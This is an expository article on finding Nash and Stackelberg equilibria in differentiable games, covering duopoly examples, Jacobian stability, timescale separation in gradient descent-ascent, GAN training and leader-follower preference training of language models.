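# Computing game equilibria by differentiating through best responses

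## Games with continuous actions and the equilibria that gradients look for

Game theory studies choices whose result for each person depends on what the others choose. Textbook games often give players a short list of moves, but many real choices are quantities, such as a price, a thermostat setting or the weights of a neural network. In a *differentiable game*, every player chooses a real number or a vector of them, and every player's cost varies smoothly with all the choices. Each player can therefore use the gradient of its cost to find the small change in its own choice that lowers the cost fastest. By taking many such steps, the players can search for an equilibrium, much as neural networks are trained.

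The other players also change their actions. A player can compute its gradient by treating those actions as fixed or by including how the others will respond, and the two gradients can lead to different equilibria. Methods that differentiate through best responses use the gradient that includes the responses.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, write a game with continuous actions as a list of cost functions $(f_1,\dots,f_n)$, each at least twice differentiable, in which player $i$ controls only its own vector and tries to minimise $f_i$. *MultiLRSGA* (2026), which covers games with many players, keeps this form and adds that each player's options form a convex, closed and bounded set. Two players are enough for most of the ideas. Player 1 picks $x$ and has cost $f_1(x,y)$, and player 2 picks $y$ and has cost $f_2(x,y)$. A profit counts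 as a negative cost. In a *zero-sum* game one player's loss is the other's gain, so $f_1=f$ and $f_2=-f$. A player's *best response* is the choice that minimises its cost given what the other does. Below, $r(x)$ is player 2's best response to $x$.

### Who moves first

Suppose two people occupy adjoining rooms, and each sets a heater without waiting for the other. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, reduce the situation to two costs:

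$$f_1=\tfrac12x^2-xy,\qquad f_2=\tfrac12y^2-xy.$$

The squared term is the energy bill, and the product stands for the heat that passes between the rooms. Whatever $y$ is, the first occupant does best with $x=y$, and the second does best by matching $x$. Any pair of equal settings is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice for every player from which no player gains by changing alone:

$$f_1(x^*,y^*)\le f_1(x,y^*)\ \text{ for all }x,\qquad f_2(x^*,y^*)\le f_2(x^*,y)\ \text{ for all }y.$$

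The players' exploitability is the total they could gain if each switched alone to a best response, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. This game has a line of Nash equilibria, so even a simple pair of costs may not determine a unique outcome.

When an authority sets a road toll, by contrast, drivers see the toll before they pick their routes, so a sensible authority works out what traffic each toll would produce before choosing one. Here player 1 is a *leader* and player 2 a *follower*. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits first, knowing that the follower will respond optimally, so $x^*$ minimises $f_1(x,r(x))$ and $y^*=r(x^*)$. If the follower has several equally good responses, the definition must specify which one the leader should assume. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) uses the one that is worst for the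 leader.

If the follower always has a single best response, a leader who moves first does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. The leader can commit to its own action from that equilibrium, and the follower's only best response is then to play the other part. This gives the leader its Nash cost, so it will choose a different action only if that is at least as good. Fiez and colleagues restate this older result and add that the follower may end up better or worse off.

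Order of play also affects whether an equilibrium exists. A Nash equilibrium always exists when each player's cost is convex in its own choice and the sets of options are convex and compact. Without convexity, there may be none. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, with player 1 minimising and player 2 maximising. The slope is zero only at the peaks and troughs of the sine. Player 1 can improve by moving off a peak and player 2 by moving off a trough, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, even against small deviations. If player 1 moves first, a solution does exist, because player 2 can respond to any $x$ by moving to the nearest peak. A zero-sum game with continuous costs on compact sets always has a solution of this kind, in which one player moves first.

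### A duopoly with two solutions

Two firms sell the same good. Firm 1 makes the quantity $q_1$, firm 2 makes $q_2$, production costs nothing, and the market price is $1-q_1-q_2$. Firm 2's profit is $q_2(1-q_1-q_2)$. Setting its derivative $1-q_1-2q_2$ to zero gives the best response

$$r(q_1)=\frac{1-q_1}{2},$$

whose slope is $-\tfrac12$: for every extra unit that firm 1 puts on the market, firm 2 withdraws half a unit.

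If the firms choose at the same time, each must be on its best-response line, and the two lines cross at $q_1=q_2=\tfrac13$. The price is then $\tfrac13$ and each firm earns $\tfrac19$. If firm 1 leads instead, it can replace $q_2$ by $r(q_1)$ in its own profit, which becomes $\tfrac12q_1(1-q_1)$. This profit is largest at $q_1=\tfrac12$. Firm 2 responds with $q_2=\tfrac14$, the price drops to $\tfrac14$, and the leader earns $\tfrac18$ and the follower $\tfrac1{16}$.

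Both solutions come from setting a derivative of the same cost, $f_1=-q_1(1-q_1-q_2)$, to zero. The *partial derivative* holds the other firm's quantity fixed. The *total derivative* adds the effect that runs through the other firm's response:

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial q_1}=2q_1+q_2-1,\qquad \frac{df_1}{dq_1}=\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial q_1}+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial q_2}\,r'(q_1)=2q_1+q_2-1-\tfrac12q_1.$$

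| Solution | $q_1,\ q_2$ | Profits | Firm 1's partial derivative | Firm 1's total derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13$ | $\tfrac19,\ \tfrac19$ | $0$ | $-\tfrac16$ |
| Stackelberg, firm 1 leading | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac14$ | $\tfrac18,\ \tfrac1{16}$ | $\tfrac14$ | $0$ |

At the Nash point the total derivative is negative, so a firm that expects its rival to cut output in response would expand. At the Stackelberg point the partial derivative is positive, so if firm 2's output were fixed at $\tfrac14$, firm 1 would rather cut back to $\tfrac38$ and earn $\tfrac9{64}$, slightly more than $\tfrac18$. Its commitment keeps it at $\tfrac12$ and also holds firm 2 down to $\tfrac14$. Choosing which derivative firm 1 follows therefore means choosing which equilibrium to look for.

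Fiez and colleagues simulated a version of this market with a price of 100 minus total output, unit costs of 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower, and noise in every gradient. When both firms followed partial derivatives, they settled at the Nash quantities of 30.67 for the leader and 33.67 for the follower. When the leader followed its total derivative and took smaller steps than the follower, they settled at 46 and 26. By the paper's profit formulas, this raises the leader's profit from about 940 to about 1,058.

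### Computing the derivatives

For general costs the total derivative has the same two parts, with vectors in place of numbers:

$$\frac{df_1}{dx}=\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}+\left(\frac{dr}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}.$$

The first part is routine to compute, but the second requires the slope of the follower's response. In general, we get this slope by either differentiating the follower's optimality condition or running the follower's learning process and differentiating through its steps.

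Software usually computes derivatives by *backpropagation*, the chain rule run backwards through a computation. The program first evaluates the function as a sequence of simple operations with known derivatives, storing the intermediate values. Then it works back from the final number, multiplying by the derivative of each operation and adding up the contributions wherever one quantity fed into several others. A single backward sweep yields the derivative with respect to every input. In the duopoly, the program goes from $q_1$ to the response $r=(1-q_1)/2$, then to the price $p=1-q_1-r$, then to the profit $pq_1$. On the way back, it adds the effects of $q_1$ on profit, which are $p$ directly, $-q_1$ through the price, and $+\tfrac12q_1$ through the rival's response. The sum, $p-q_1+\tfrac12q_1$, is the total derivative of profit. If the programmer had entered $r$ as a constant, the last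 term would be missing and the sweep would return the partial derivative.

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) sorts gradient methods for problems that contain an equilibrium into two groups. One group uses the implicit function theorem to get a derivative from an optimality condition, and the other backpropagates through the unrolled steps of a converging process. Both assume that the inner game has a unique Nash equilibrium, which does not hold in the heated rooms example.

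### From market leaders to machine learning

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the leader's problem, in which a firm moves first and anticipates its rivals' responses, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934). The simultaneous duopoly dates back to Augustin Cournot in the nineteenth century.

John Danskin's *The Theory of Max-Min and Its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (1967) supplied the calculus for the zero-sum case. Let $\phi(x)=\max_yf(x,y)$ be player 1's loss from playing $x$ when the opponent chooses the worst reply for player 1. Danskin gave a formula for the rate at which $\phi$ changes in any direction. When the worst reply is unique, the derivative of $\phi$ is the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x$, with $y$ held at that reply. The formula can ignore how the reply shifts with $x$ because, at a maximum over $y$, a small shift in $y$ does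 not change $f$ to first order. When there are several worst replies, $\phi$ can have a kink, where it has no derivative.

Bilevel optimisation studies problems whose constraints include the solution of another optimisation problem. It extended the leader's problem beyond markets and weapons to tolls and structural design. The same nested structure then appeared in several areas of machine learning. In hyperparameter optimisation, the outer problem is to choose a setting of the training procedure, and the inner problem is to train the model. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces imitation data while a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020) recount in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* that the "unrolled" GANs of 2017 updated the generator by taking into account several of the discriminator's future learning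 steps, but that most of the theory still treated both as moving at once.

In 2019 two groups independently proposed local definitions of equilibrium for games with an order of play. Jin and colleagues defined the *local minimax point*, a local Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Fiez and colleagues defined the *differential Stackelberg equilibrium*, which also covers games that are not zero-sum. Yurii Evtushenko had proposed a similar notion in 1974, but Jin and colleagues point out that checking whether a point meets his definition takes more than the function values near it.

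### Derivative tests for a local equilibrium

At a *local Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by making a small change to their own strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. This local definition is used for two reasons. Finding a global equilibrium includes finding the global minimum of an arbitrary smooth function as a special case, which is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Gradients also give information only about a small neighbourhood.

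The tests resemble the second-derivative test for an ordinary minimum. A point is a *differential Nash equilibrium* in the sense of Ratliff and colleagues if

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}=0,\quad \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}=0,\quad \frac{\partial^2f_1}{\partial x^2}\succ0,\quad \frac{\partial^2f_2}{\partial y^2}\succ0,$$

where $\succ0$ means that the matrix is positive definite, so that the cost curves upwards in every direction. Each player sits at the bottom of its own valley while the other holds still. These conditions are sufficient for a strict local Nash equilibrium. The necessary conditions are slightly weaker, since they allow zero curvature.

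For a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, total derivatives replace the leader's partial ones:

$$\frac{df_1}{dx}=0,\quad \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}=0,\quad \frac{d^2f_1}{dx^2}\succ0,\quad \frac{\partial^2f_2}{\partial y^2}\succ0.$$

Fiez and colleagues stated it this way in 2020, but their 2019 version lacked the fourth condition. That condition ensures that the follower is at a local minimum of its cost, not a maximum. It also guarantees a smooth response function nearby, without which the leader's total derivative would be undefined. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares the idea to a strict local optimum in a problem with one decision-maker. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026) cautions, and the duopoly confirms, that a point where the leader's total derivative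 vanishes need not be stationary for both players in the ordinary sense.

Zero-sum games are special here, for Danskin's reason. If $\partial f/\partial y=0$, the response term in the leader's derivative is zero, so the first-order conditions for the two equilibria coincide, as Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, note. Only the curvature conditions differ. With one number per player, Nash requires $f_{xx}>0$ and Stackelberg requires

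$$f_{xx}-\frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}}>0,$$

both together with $f_{yy}<0$ for the maximising follower (subscripts denote second derivatives). Since $f_{yy}$ is negative, the extra term can only help, and every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The converse fails. Jin and colleagues use $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$. At the origin the minimiser would gain by moving if $y$ stayed put, because $-x^2$ slopes down on both sides. But the follower answers $x$ with $y=\tfrac52x$, after which player 1 pays $\tfrac{21}4x^2$ and wishes it had stayed at zero. Outside zero-sum games there is no such nesting, and in the duopoly each of the two solutions fails the other's test.

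Some points satisfy the definitions but fail the strict tests. The simplest example is the origin of $f=xy$, which is a local equilibrium under either order of play although the follower's curvature is zero everywhere. Such points are rare in a precise sense. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that in almost all zero-sum games every local Nash equilibrium passes the differential test, and that equilibria that pass it survive small smooth changes to the costs. Fiez and colleagues prove the same for Stackelberg equilibria of zero-sum games. However, "almost all" refers to the space of all smooth functions, and people do not choose games from that space at random. Games in which two players randomise over short lists of moves have costs of the $xy$ type, and they are among the most studied.

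A more serious limitation arises when the follower can switch between distant choices. Jin and colleagues consider $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, where $x$ runs from $-1$ to $1$ and $y$ from $-2\pi$ to $2\pi$. Player 1's best commitment is $x=0$, which the follower meets with $y=\pi$ or $y=-\pi$, but the derivative with respect to $x$ at these points is $\pm0.2\pi$, not zero. The follower prefers $\pi$ if player 1 moves right and $-\pi$ if player 1 moves left. Either move makes player 1 worse off, so $\phi$ has a V-shaped minimum at $x=0$. A derivative test at a single point cannot detect a solution of this kind. Games can also have several local equilibria that all pass the derivative tests. Fiez and colleagues place two players on a circle, where both are drawn to the same spot but want to avoid each other, and find two Nash and two Stackelberg equilibria. The starting positions determine which one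 the learning reaches.

### The game Jacobian and local stability

Passing an equilibrium test does not guarantee that a learning process will arrive. The simplest process is *simultaneous gradient play*, in which every player steps along its own partial derivative at the same time. Its behaviour near a stationary point depends on the *game Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of all the players' own gradients:

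$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{\partial^2f_1}{\partial x^2}&\dfrac{\partial^2f_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\partial^2f_2}{\partial y\,\partial x}&\dfrac{\partial^2f_2}{\partial y^2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

For very small steps, a small displacement $\delta$ from the stationary point changes at the rate $-J\delta$. Mazumdar and colleagues explain that if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a positive real part, the point is locally asymptotically stable, and play that starts close enough converges to it exponentially fast. If some eigenvalue has a negative real part, some displacements grow. A single player's second-derivative matrix is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues, but $J$ is usually not symmetric and can have complex ones, which make the players circle the point as they approach it or move away.

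At the duopoly's Nash point

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and 3, so the point is stable. With a finite learning rate $\gamma$, each step multiplies the two components of the error by $1-\gamma$ and $1-3\gamma$, and the process converges as long as $\gamma$ is below $\tfrac23$. The same test works for a leader who follows its total derivative, once that derivative's own slopes replace the first row. The row becomes $(\tfrac32,\,1)$, the eigenvalues are about 0.72 and 2.78, and the Stackelberg point is stable as well.

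In the heated-rooms example, by contrast, the diagonal entries of $J$ are 1 and the others are $-1$, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to movement along the line of equilibria. Ratliff and colleagues remove this degeneracy by changing the first occupant's cost to $\tfrac12x^2-axy$, which leaves the origin as the only equilibrium for any $a$ other than 1. The origin passes the differential Nash test for every $a$, because the test involves only the diagonal of $J$. But for positive $a$ the eigenvalues are $1\pm\sqrt a$, so one is negative when $a$ exceeds 1. With $a=2$, the first occupant's best response is to double the second's setting, the second's is to match the first's, and gradient play moves away from the equilibrium. A differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game cannot be unstable in this way, because the off-diagonal blocks cancel when $J$ is added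 to its transpose, and the positive curvatures that remain force every eigenvalue to have a positive real part.

Researchers disagree about how to treat such unstable equilibria. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) treats stable points and local Nash equilibria as separate candidates for what a learning process should find. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) prefers stable points and gives an example, due to Alistair Letcher, of a local Nash equilibrium that is not a stable point. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) rejects Nash equilibrium as the goal of multi-agent learning, citing a game in which both players have cost $xy$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, although both players could lower their costs without limit by moving in opposite directions. That game is degenerate, and its origin fails the differential Nash test. The rooms example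 with $a=2$ has the same problem without being degenerate, since the origin passes the test but both occupants would be better off if they turned their heaters up together.

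## When each player follows only its own gradient

The cheapest way to look for an equilibrium is simultaneous gradient play, in which every player follows its own partial derivative and ignores how the others will respond. With learning rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, one round is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\gamma_1\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}(x_k,y_k),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k-\gamma_2\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}(x_k,y_k).$$

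In a zero-sum game, player 1 moves down the slope of $f$ while player 2 moves up it, hence the name *gradient descent-ascent*. Each round needs only one gradient per player, and neither player has to know the other's cost function. Methods that differentiate through responses require more computation, so they have to outperform this baseline to be worth using.

When a single learner takes small enough gradient steps, its cost keeps falling, so it can never return to an earlier point. With two learners, each one's step is guaranteed to lower its cost only if the other stays put. Mazumdar and colleagues stress that the players' combined motion is in general not the descent of any single function. The players can therefore cycle endlessly or stop at points that are not equilibria.

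### Circling the equilibrium

In the game $f=xy$, the origin is the only equilibrium. With very small steps, the players move according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad\frac{dy}{dt}=x,$$

so the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $2x(-y)+2y(x)=0$, and they circle the origin for ever. While $x$ is positive, player 2 gains by raising $y$. Once $y$ is positive, player 1 gains by lowering $x$, and it carries on until $x$ is negative and player 2 has a reason to lower $y$ again.

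Steps of finite size $\eta$ make matters worse:

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by about half a per cent per step, which makes it about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift without reversing it. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same continuous time and still increase the distance by about 65%.

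The same thing happens in a toy GAN that Lars Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2018. All the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a single weight $\omega$. The loss depends only on the product $\theta\omega$, so near the equilibrium the game behaves like $xy$. Fiez and Ratliff show that the two networks oscillate whatever the ratio of their learning rates. But adding a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\omega^2$ to the discriminator's loss makes that loss curve upwards, and the equilibrium becomes stable for every positive $\mu$ and every ratio. Other remedies don't change the game but use second derivatives to correct the players' steps.

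### Missing equilibria and stopping elsewhere

The game $xy$ is degenerate, but gradient play can also fail in games that are not. Mazumdar and colleagues found that smooth games can have equilibria that do not attract gradient play, as well as points that attract it but are not equilibria.

The heated rooms with $a=2$ have a Nash equilibrium at the origin that gradient play misses, because one eigenvalue of the game Jacobian is negative. Play moves away from the origin unless it starts exactly on the line $y=-x/\sqrt2$, where a random starting point has probability zero of lying. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient play almost surely avoids all Nash equilibria of this type, even when the players have only noisy estimates of their gradients. They also found many linear-quadratic games, a standard test bed for multi-agent learning, in which the avoided point was a global Nash equilibrium.

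In zero-sum games, every differential Nash equilibrium attracts gradient play, but other points can attract it too. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, proved that for small steps, and under mild assumptions, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent include the local Nash equilibria and, in some games, other points. An "optimistic" variant, which also uses the previous gradient to extrapolate, keeps all of these stable points and may add more.

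A small example shows how a player can get stuck at its worst choice. Let

$$f=x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2,\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace of $J$ is 1 and its determinant is 2. For a two-by-two matrix, a positive trace and a positive determinant mean that both eigenvalues have positive real parts, so the origin is stable. Yet player 2 wants to maximize $f$, which equals $\tfrac12y^2$ when $x=0$, so it would gain by moving in either direction. It stays at the origin because player 1 reacts to its moves. If $y$ rises a little, $x$ moves toward $-y$, and player 2's slope $2x+y$ turns negative, which pushes $y$ back.

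The origin of this game would be an equilibrium if player 2 moved first and allowed for player 1's response. With one number per player, every non-degenerate point that attracts gradient descent-ascent is a local equilibrium for one order of play or the other. This can fail with two numbers per player. Up to a constant factor, one of Fiez and Ratliff's examples adds to this game its mirror image, $-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-y^2$, played with a second pair of numbers. In the second game, the origin is a maximum along the minimiser's own variable, and it is an equilibrium only if the minimiser moves first. The origin is therefore not an equilibrium of the combined game under either order of play, but it still attracts the players when their learning rates are equal.

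### A faster follower

One fix keeps the same partial derivatives and changes only the learning rates. Let $\tau=\gamma_2/\gamma_1$ be the *timescale separation*. If $\tau$ is large, the follower has nearly finished adapting before the leader moves noticeably, so the leader always computes its gradient close to the follower's best response. In a zero-sum game, the leader then doesn't need to differentiate through the response, because by Danskin's formula the partial derivative at a best response already equals the total derivative.

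Consider

$$f=-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2,$$

with player 1 minimising and player 2 maximising. As in the earlier example $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the origin is a local minimax point but not a Nash equilibrium. The follower's best response is $y=2x$, after which player 1 pays $x^2$. A follower that learns $\tau$ times as fast multiplies the second row of the game Jacobian by $\tau$:

$$J_\tau=\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\-2\tau&\tau\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{trace}=\tau-2,\qquad\text{determinant}=2\tau.$$

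The determinant is always positive, so the origin is stable exactly when $\tau>2$. The last column of the table gives the upper limit on the leader's learning rate $\gamma_1$, above which finite steps overshoot and diverge.

| $\tau$ | Eigenvalues of $J_\tau$ | Motion near the origin | Limit on $\gamma_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.5\pm1.32i$ | spirals away | none works |
| 2 | $\pm2i$ | circles | none works |
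| 3 | $0.5\pm2.40i$ | spirals in slowly | 0.17 |
| 10 | $4\pm2i$ | spirals in quickly | 0.40 |
| 20 | 2.6 and 15.4 | approaches without circling | 0.13 |
| 100 | 2.1 and 95.9 | approaches without circling | 0.02 |

More separation helps only up to a point. Above a ratio of about 11.7, the circling stops and the eigenvalues split. The smaller one falls towards 2, the curvature of the leader's cost $x^2$. The larger one grows with $\tau$, so the leader must take ever smaller steps.

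### What a large enough ratio guarantees

Jin and colleagues proved that, in the limit of an infinitely fast follower, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. The split in the table explains why. As $\tau$ grows, one group of eigenvalues approaches those of the leader's total second derivative $d^2f/dx^2$, and the other grows in proportion to $\tau$, with signs matching the follower's own curvature. Stability requires both groups to be positive, which is the second-derivative test for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff point out that control theorists had long known an equivalent result for physical systems with fast and slow parts.

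In practice the ratio must be finite, and no finite ratio works for every game. In the family $f=-\tfrac a2x^2+bxy-\tfrac12y^2$ with $b^2>a>0$, the origin is a local minimax point, but it is stable only when the ratio $\tau$ exceeds $a$, so any ratio fixed in advance fails for games with a larger $a$. Jin and colleagues gave counterexamples of this kind, as well as games in which a point that is not local minimax is stable at the chosen ratio.

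Fiez and Ratliff fixed the game first and then looked for a ratio. They considered stationary points at which neither the follower's curvature nor the leader's total curvature has a zero eigenvalue. Such a point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold $\tau^*$ if and only if it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. For a differential Nash equilibrium, the threshold is zero. A second theorem shows that each false attractor, meaning a point of this kind that is stable at equal rates but is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, becomes unstable at every ratio above some finite $\tau_0$. In the combined game above, this happens at $\tau=2$.

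The proof also gives a way to compute $\tau^*$. As $\tau$ changes, a point can gain or lose stability only when eigenvalues reach the imaginary axis. Fiez and Ratliff construct a polynomial in $\tau$ that is zero whenever this happens, and its largest positive root is $\tau^*$. However, the calculation requires the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which are unknown until the equilibrium is found, so in practice people tune the ratio by trial and error.

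One of the paper's simulations uses a four-dimensional game with a false attractor at the origin and two Nash equilibria. From the same starting point, play settled at the false attractor with $\tau=0.75$, circled it with $\tau=2$, and reached a Nash equilibrium with $\tau=5$ or $12$. Another game has one Nash equilibrium and two Stackelberg equilibria that are not Nash. Players starting from $(-10,-2)$ reached the Nash equilibrium at about $(10.6,-9.0)$ when their rates were equal, but higher ratios took them to a much closer Stackelberg equilibrium at about $(-11.0,-11.0)$. From some other starting points, the players had reached no equilibrium after 75,000 steps. This is consistent with the theorems, which cover only play that starts close enough to an equilibrium and do not rule out cycles elsewhere.

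Timescale separation has a more basic limitation outside zero-sum games, because the ratio can change which stationary points are stable but cannot move them. In the duopoly, even if firm 2 adjusts very fast, firm 1 still stops where its partial derivative is zero, so the firms end up at the Nash quantities. No ratio stabilises the heated rooms with $a=2$, where the determinant is $-\tau$.

### Learning rates in image generation

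GANs were a standard way to generate images when this theory appeared, and practitioners already trained the discriminator faster than the generator. Some let the discriminator take several steps for each generator step, which requires extra gradient computations. Others gave it a higher learning rate, as Martin Heusel and colleagues did in 2017. Fiez and Ratliff object that the convergence guarantee in the 2017 work applies only to training that starts near a Nash equilibrium.

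In their own experiments in 2020, they kept the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and varied only the ratio. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and repeated every run three times. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which compare the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The scores come from runs with the weaker of two discriminator penalties, after 300,000 updates and with heavy averaging of the generator's weights.

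| Data | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=2$ | $\tau=4$ | $\tau=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.40 | 18.50 | 17.72 | 18.45 |
| CelebA | 5.72 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 5.21 |

Most of the gain came from doubling the discriminator's learning rate, and a ratio of 8 did worse than 4 on both datasets. An intermediate ratio also did best in the quadratic example. This similarity is only suggestive, because the theorems do not strictly cover the networks' loss, which was not zero-sum, or their optimiser, which rescales gradients.

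### When the follower's cost is flat

The finite-ratio theorems require the follower's second derivative to have no zero eigenvalue. A large network can easily violate this condition, since its weights may be able to change in many directions without affecting the cost. The origin of $xy$ is a local minimax point that violates it, because the follower's second derivative is zero there. The eigenvalues of $J_\tau$ at the origin are $\pm i\sqrt\tau$, so gradient descent-ascent with finite steps spirals outwards at every ratio. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) prove in *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* that, at large ratios, gradient descent-ascent avoids a class of such points from almost every start.

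They replace the plain gradient step with an *extragradient* step, a method that Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976. Both players take a trial step and compute their gradients at the trial point. They then go back to where they were and take the real step with those gradients. On $xy$ with equal rates, the new position is

$$x'=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,\qquad y'=(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x,$$

and the squared distance from the origin is multiplied by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is less than 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance shrinks about 145-fold over 1,000 steps, where plain gradient steps would increase it by about the same factor. The price is a second gradient per player in every round.

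The second-derivative test must also change when the follower's objective is flat in some direction, because the usual formula for the leader's total curvature divides by the follower's curvature, which is zero there. Chae and colleagues test the leader's curvature only in directions that keep the follower's flat directions flat. They can skip the others because a move that tilts a flat direction gives the follower a slope to exploit at once, so the leader has no reason to make it. In $xy$, any change in $x$ tilts the line along which $y$ moves, so no directions are left to test and the origin passes.

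Let $L$ be an upper bound on the size of the game Jacobian. Their main theorem shows that, when the ratio is large enough, extragradient is stable at a point that passes the test and has an invertible Jacobian, for step sizes in some range just below $1/L$. The theorem also requires a condition on how the eigenvalues approach the imaginary axis. That condition is hard to check, and it means a step can be too small as well as too large. If the ratio is large enough and the step is below about $0.62/L$, extragradient started from almost any point also avoids points that clearly fail the test. Convergence from distant starting points requires stronger assumptions, for example that the players' combined step never points away from some solution.

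### Language models as leader and follower

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) applies two-timescale gradient descent-ascent to training language models on human preferences. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a score to people's comparisons of responses and then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. A single score cannot represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An earlier alternative is to find a Nash equilibrium between two models that respond at the same time. When the three preferences are equally strong, each model in that equilibrium picks A, B or C at random.

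In the Stackelberg version, the leader writes a response to a prompt, and the follower reads both and writes an improved response. A preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the leader's response to the follower's. The leader learns to raise this probability and the follower to lower it, while a penalty discourages both from drifting too far from the original model. In the three-way cycle, the follower learns to answer A with C, B with A and C with B. A user who keeps asking for improvements therefore sees all three options within three responses, whereas three independent draws from the Nash solution include the user's favourite only 70% of the time.

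In the basic algorithm, the follower's learning rate is $\kappa$ times the leader's. The version for large models uses one network for both roles and switches between them by changing the prompt. It therefore has only one learning rate, and $\kappa$ becomes the weight on the follower's part of the training loss. This separates the timescales less strictly than in the theorems, where the two players have separate parameters. The game also depends less on timescale separation than the earlier examples do. If each policy is a table of probabilities, the objective is concave for the leader and convex for the follower, so the game has the same value whichever player optimises first. The follower's advantage comes from reading the leader's response. With neural networks, the objective may lose this shape. Even for tables, Pásztor and colleagues guarantee only that the average of the policies over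 training converges, not the final policy.

The first experiments started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. The preference model combined five scores, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and its preferences contained cycles on 57% of the test prompts. Pásztor and colleagues tried values of 1, 5 and 10 for $\kappa$ and chose 5. The preference model preferred the leader's responses to the original model's 73% of the time and rated them equal to the Nash method's. It preferred the follower's responses to the original model's 80% of the time and to the Nash method's 59% of the time.

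The follower's result takes two rounds of writing, but a second attempt alone does not seem to explain the gain. When the Nash-trained model tried to improve its own responses, the preference model favoured the new version only 49% of the time, compared with 61% when the trained follower revised its leader's responses. The follower also improved responses from models it had not trained with. All these figures come from the preference model that guided the training, so they measure success at the training objective more directly than human preferences.

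The choice of $\kappa$ made a modest difference. On held-out prompts, raising it from 1 to 5 increased the follower's preference rate over the original model from 78% to 81% and lowered the leader's from 76% to 72%. At 10, both did worse than at 5. In a model three times as large, $\kappa=1$ produced the highest scores of all, but with short, empty replies that asked the user for more information.

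The advantage over the Nash method also faded in larger models:

| Starting model | Leader preferred to Nash method | Follower preferred to Nash method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50% | 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 38% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 49% |

The leader in the largest of these was still improving when training stopped, and $\kappa$ was tuned only on the two smaller models, so longer training or a different $\kappa$ might narrow the gap.

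A separate run used an 8-billion-parameter model and a different source of preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses and the score is adjusted for their length, the starting model won 9% of comparisons, the trained leader 35% and the trained follower 45%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the starting model scored 67% and the trained leader 72%, but the trained follower scored only 62%. The starting model also scored lower, at 60%, when prompted to act as the follower, and Pásztor and colleagues think the longer prompt may be the cause.

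## The implicit gradient: differentiating the follower's optimality condition

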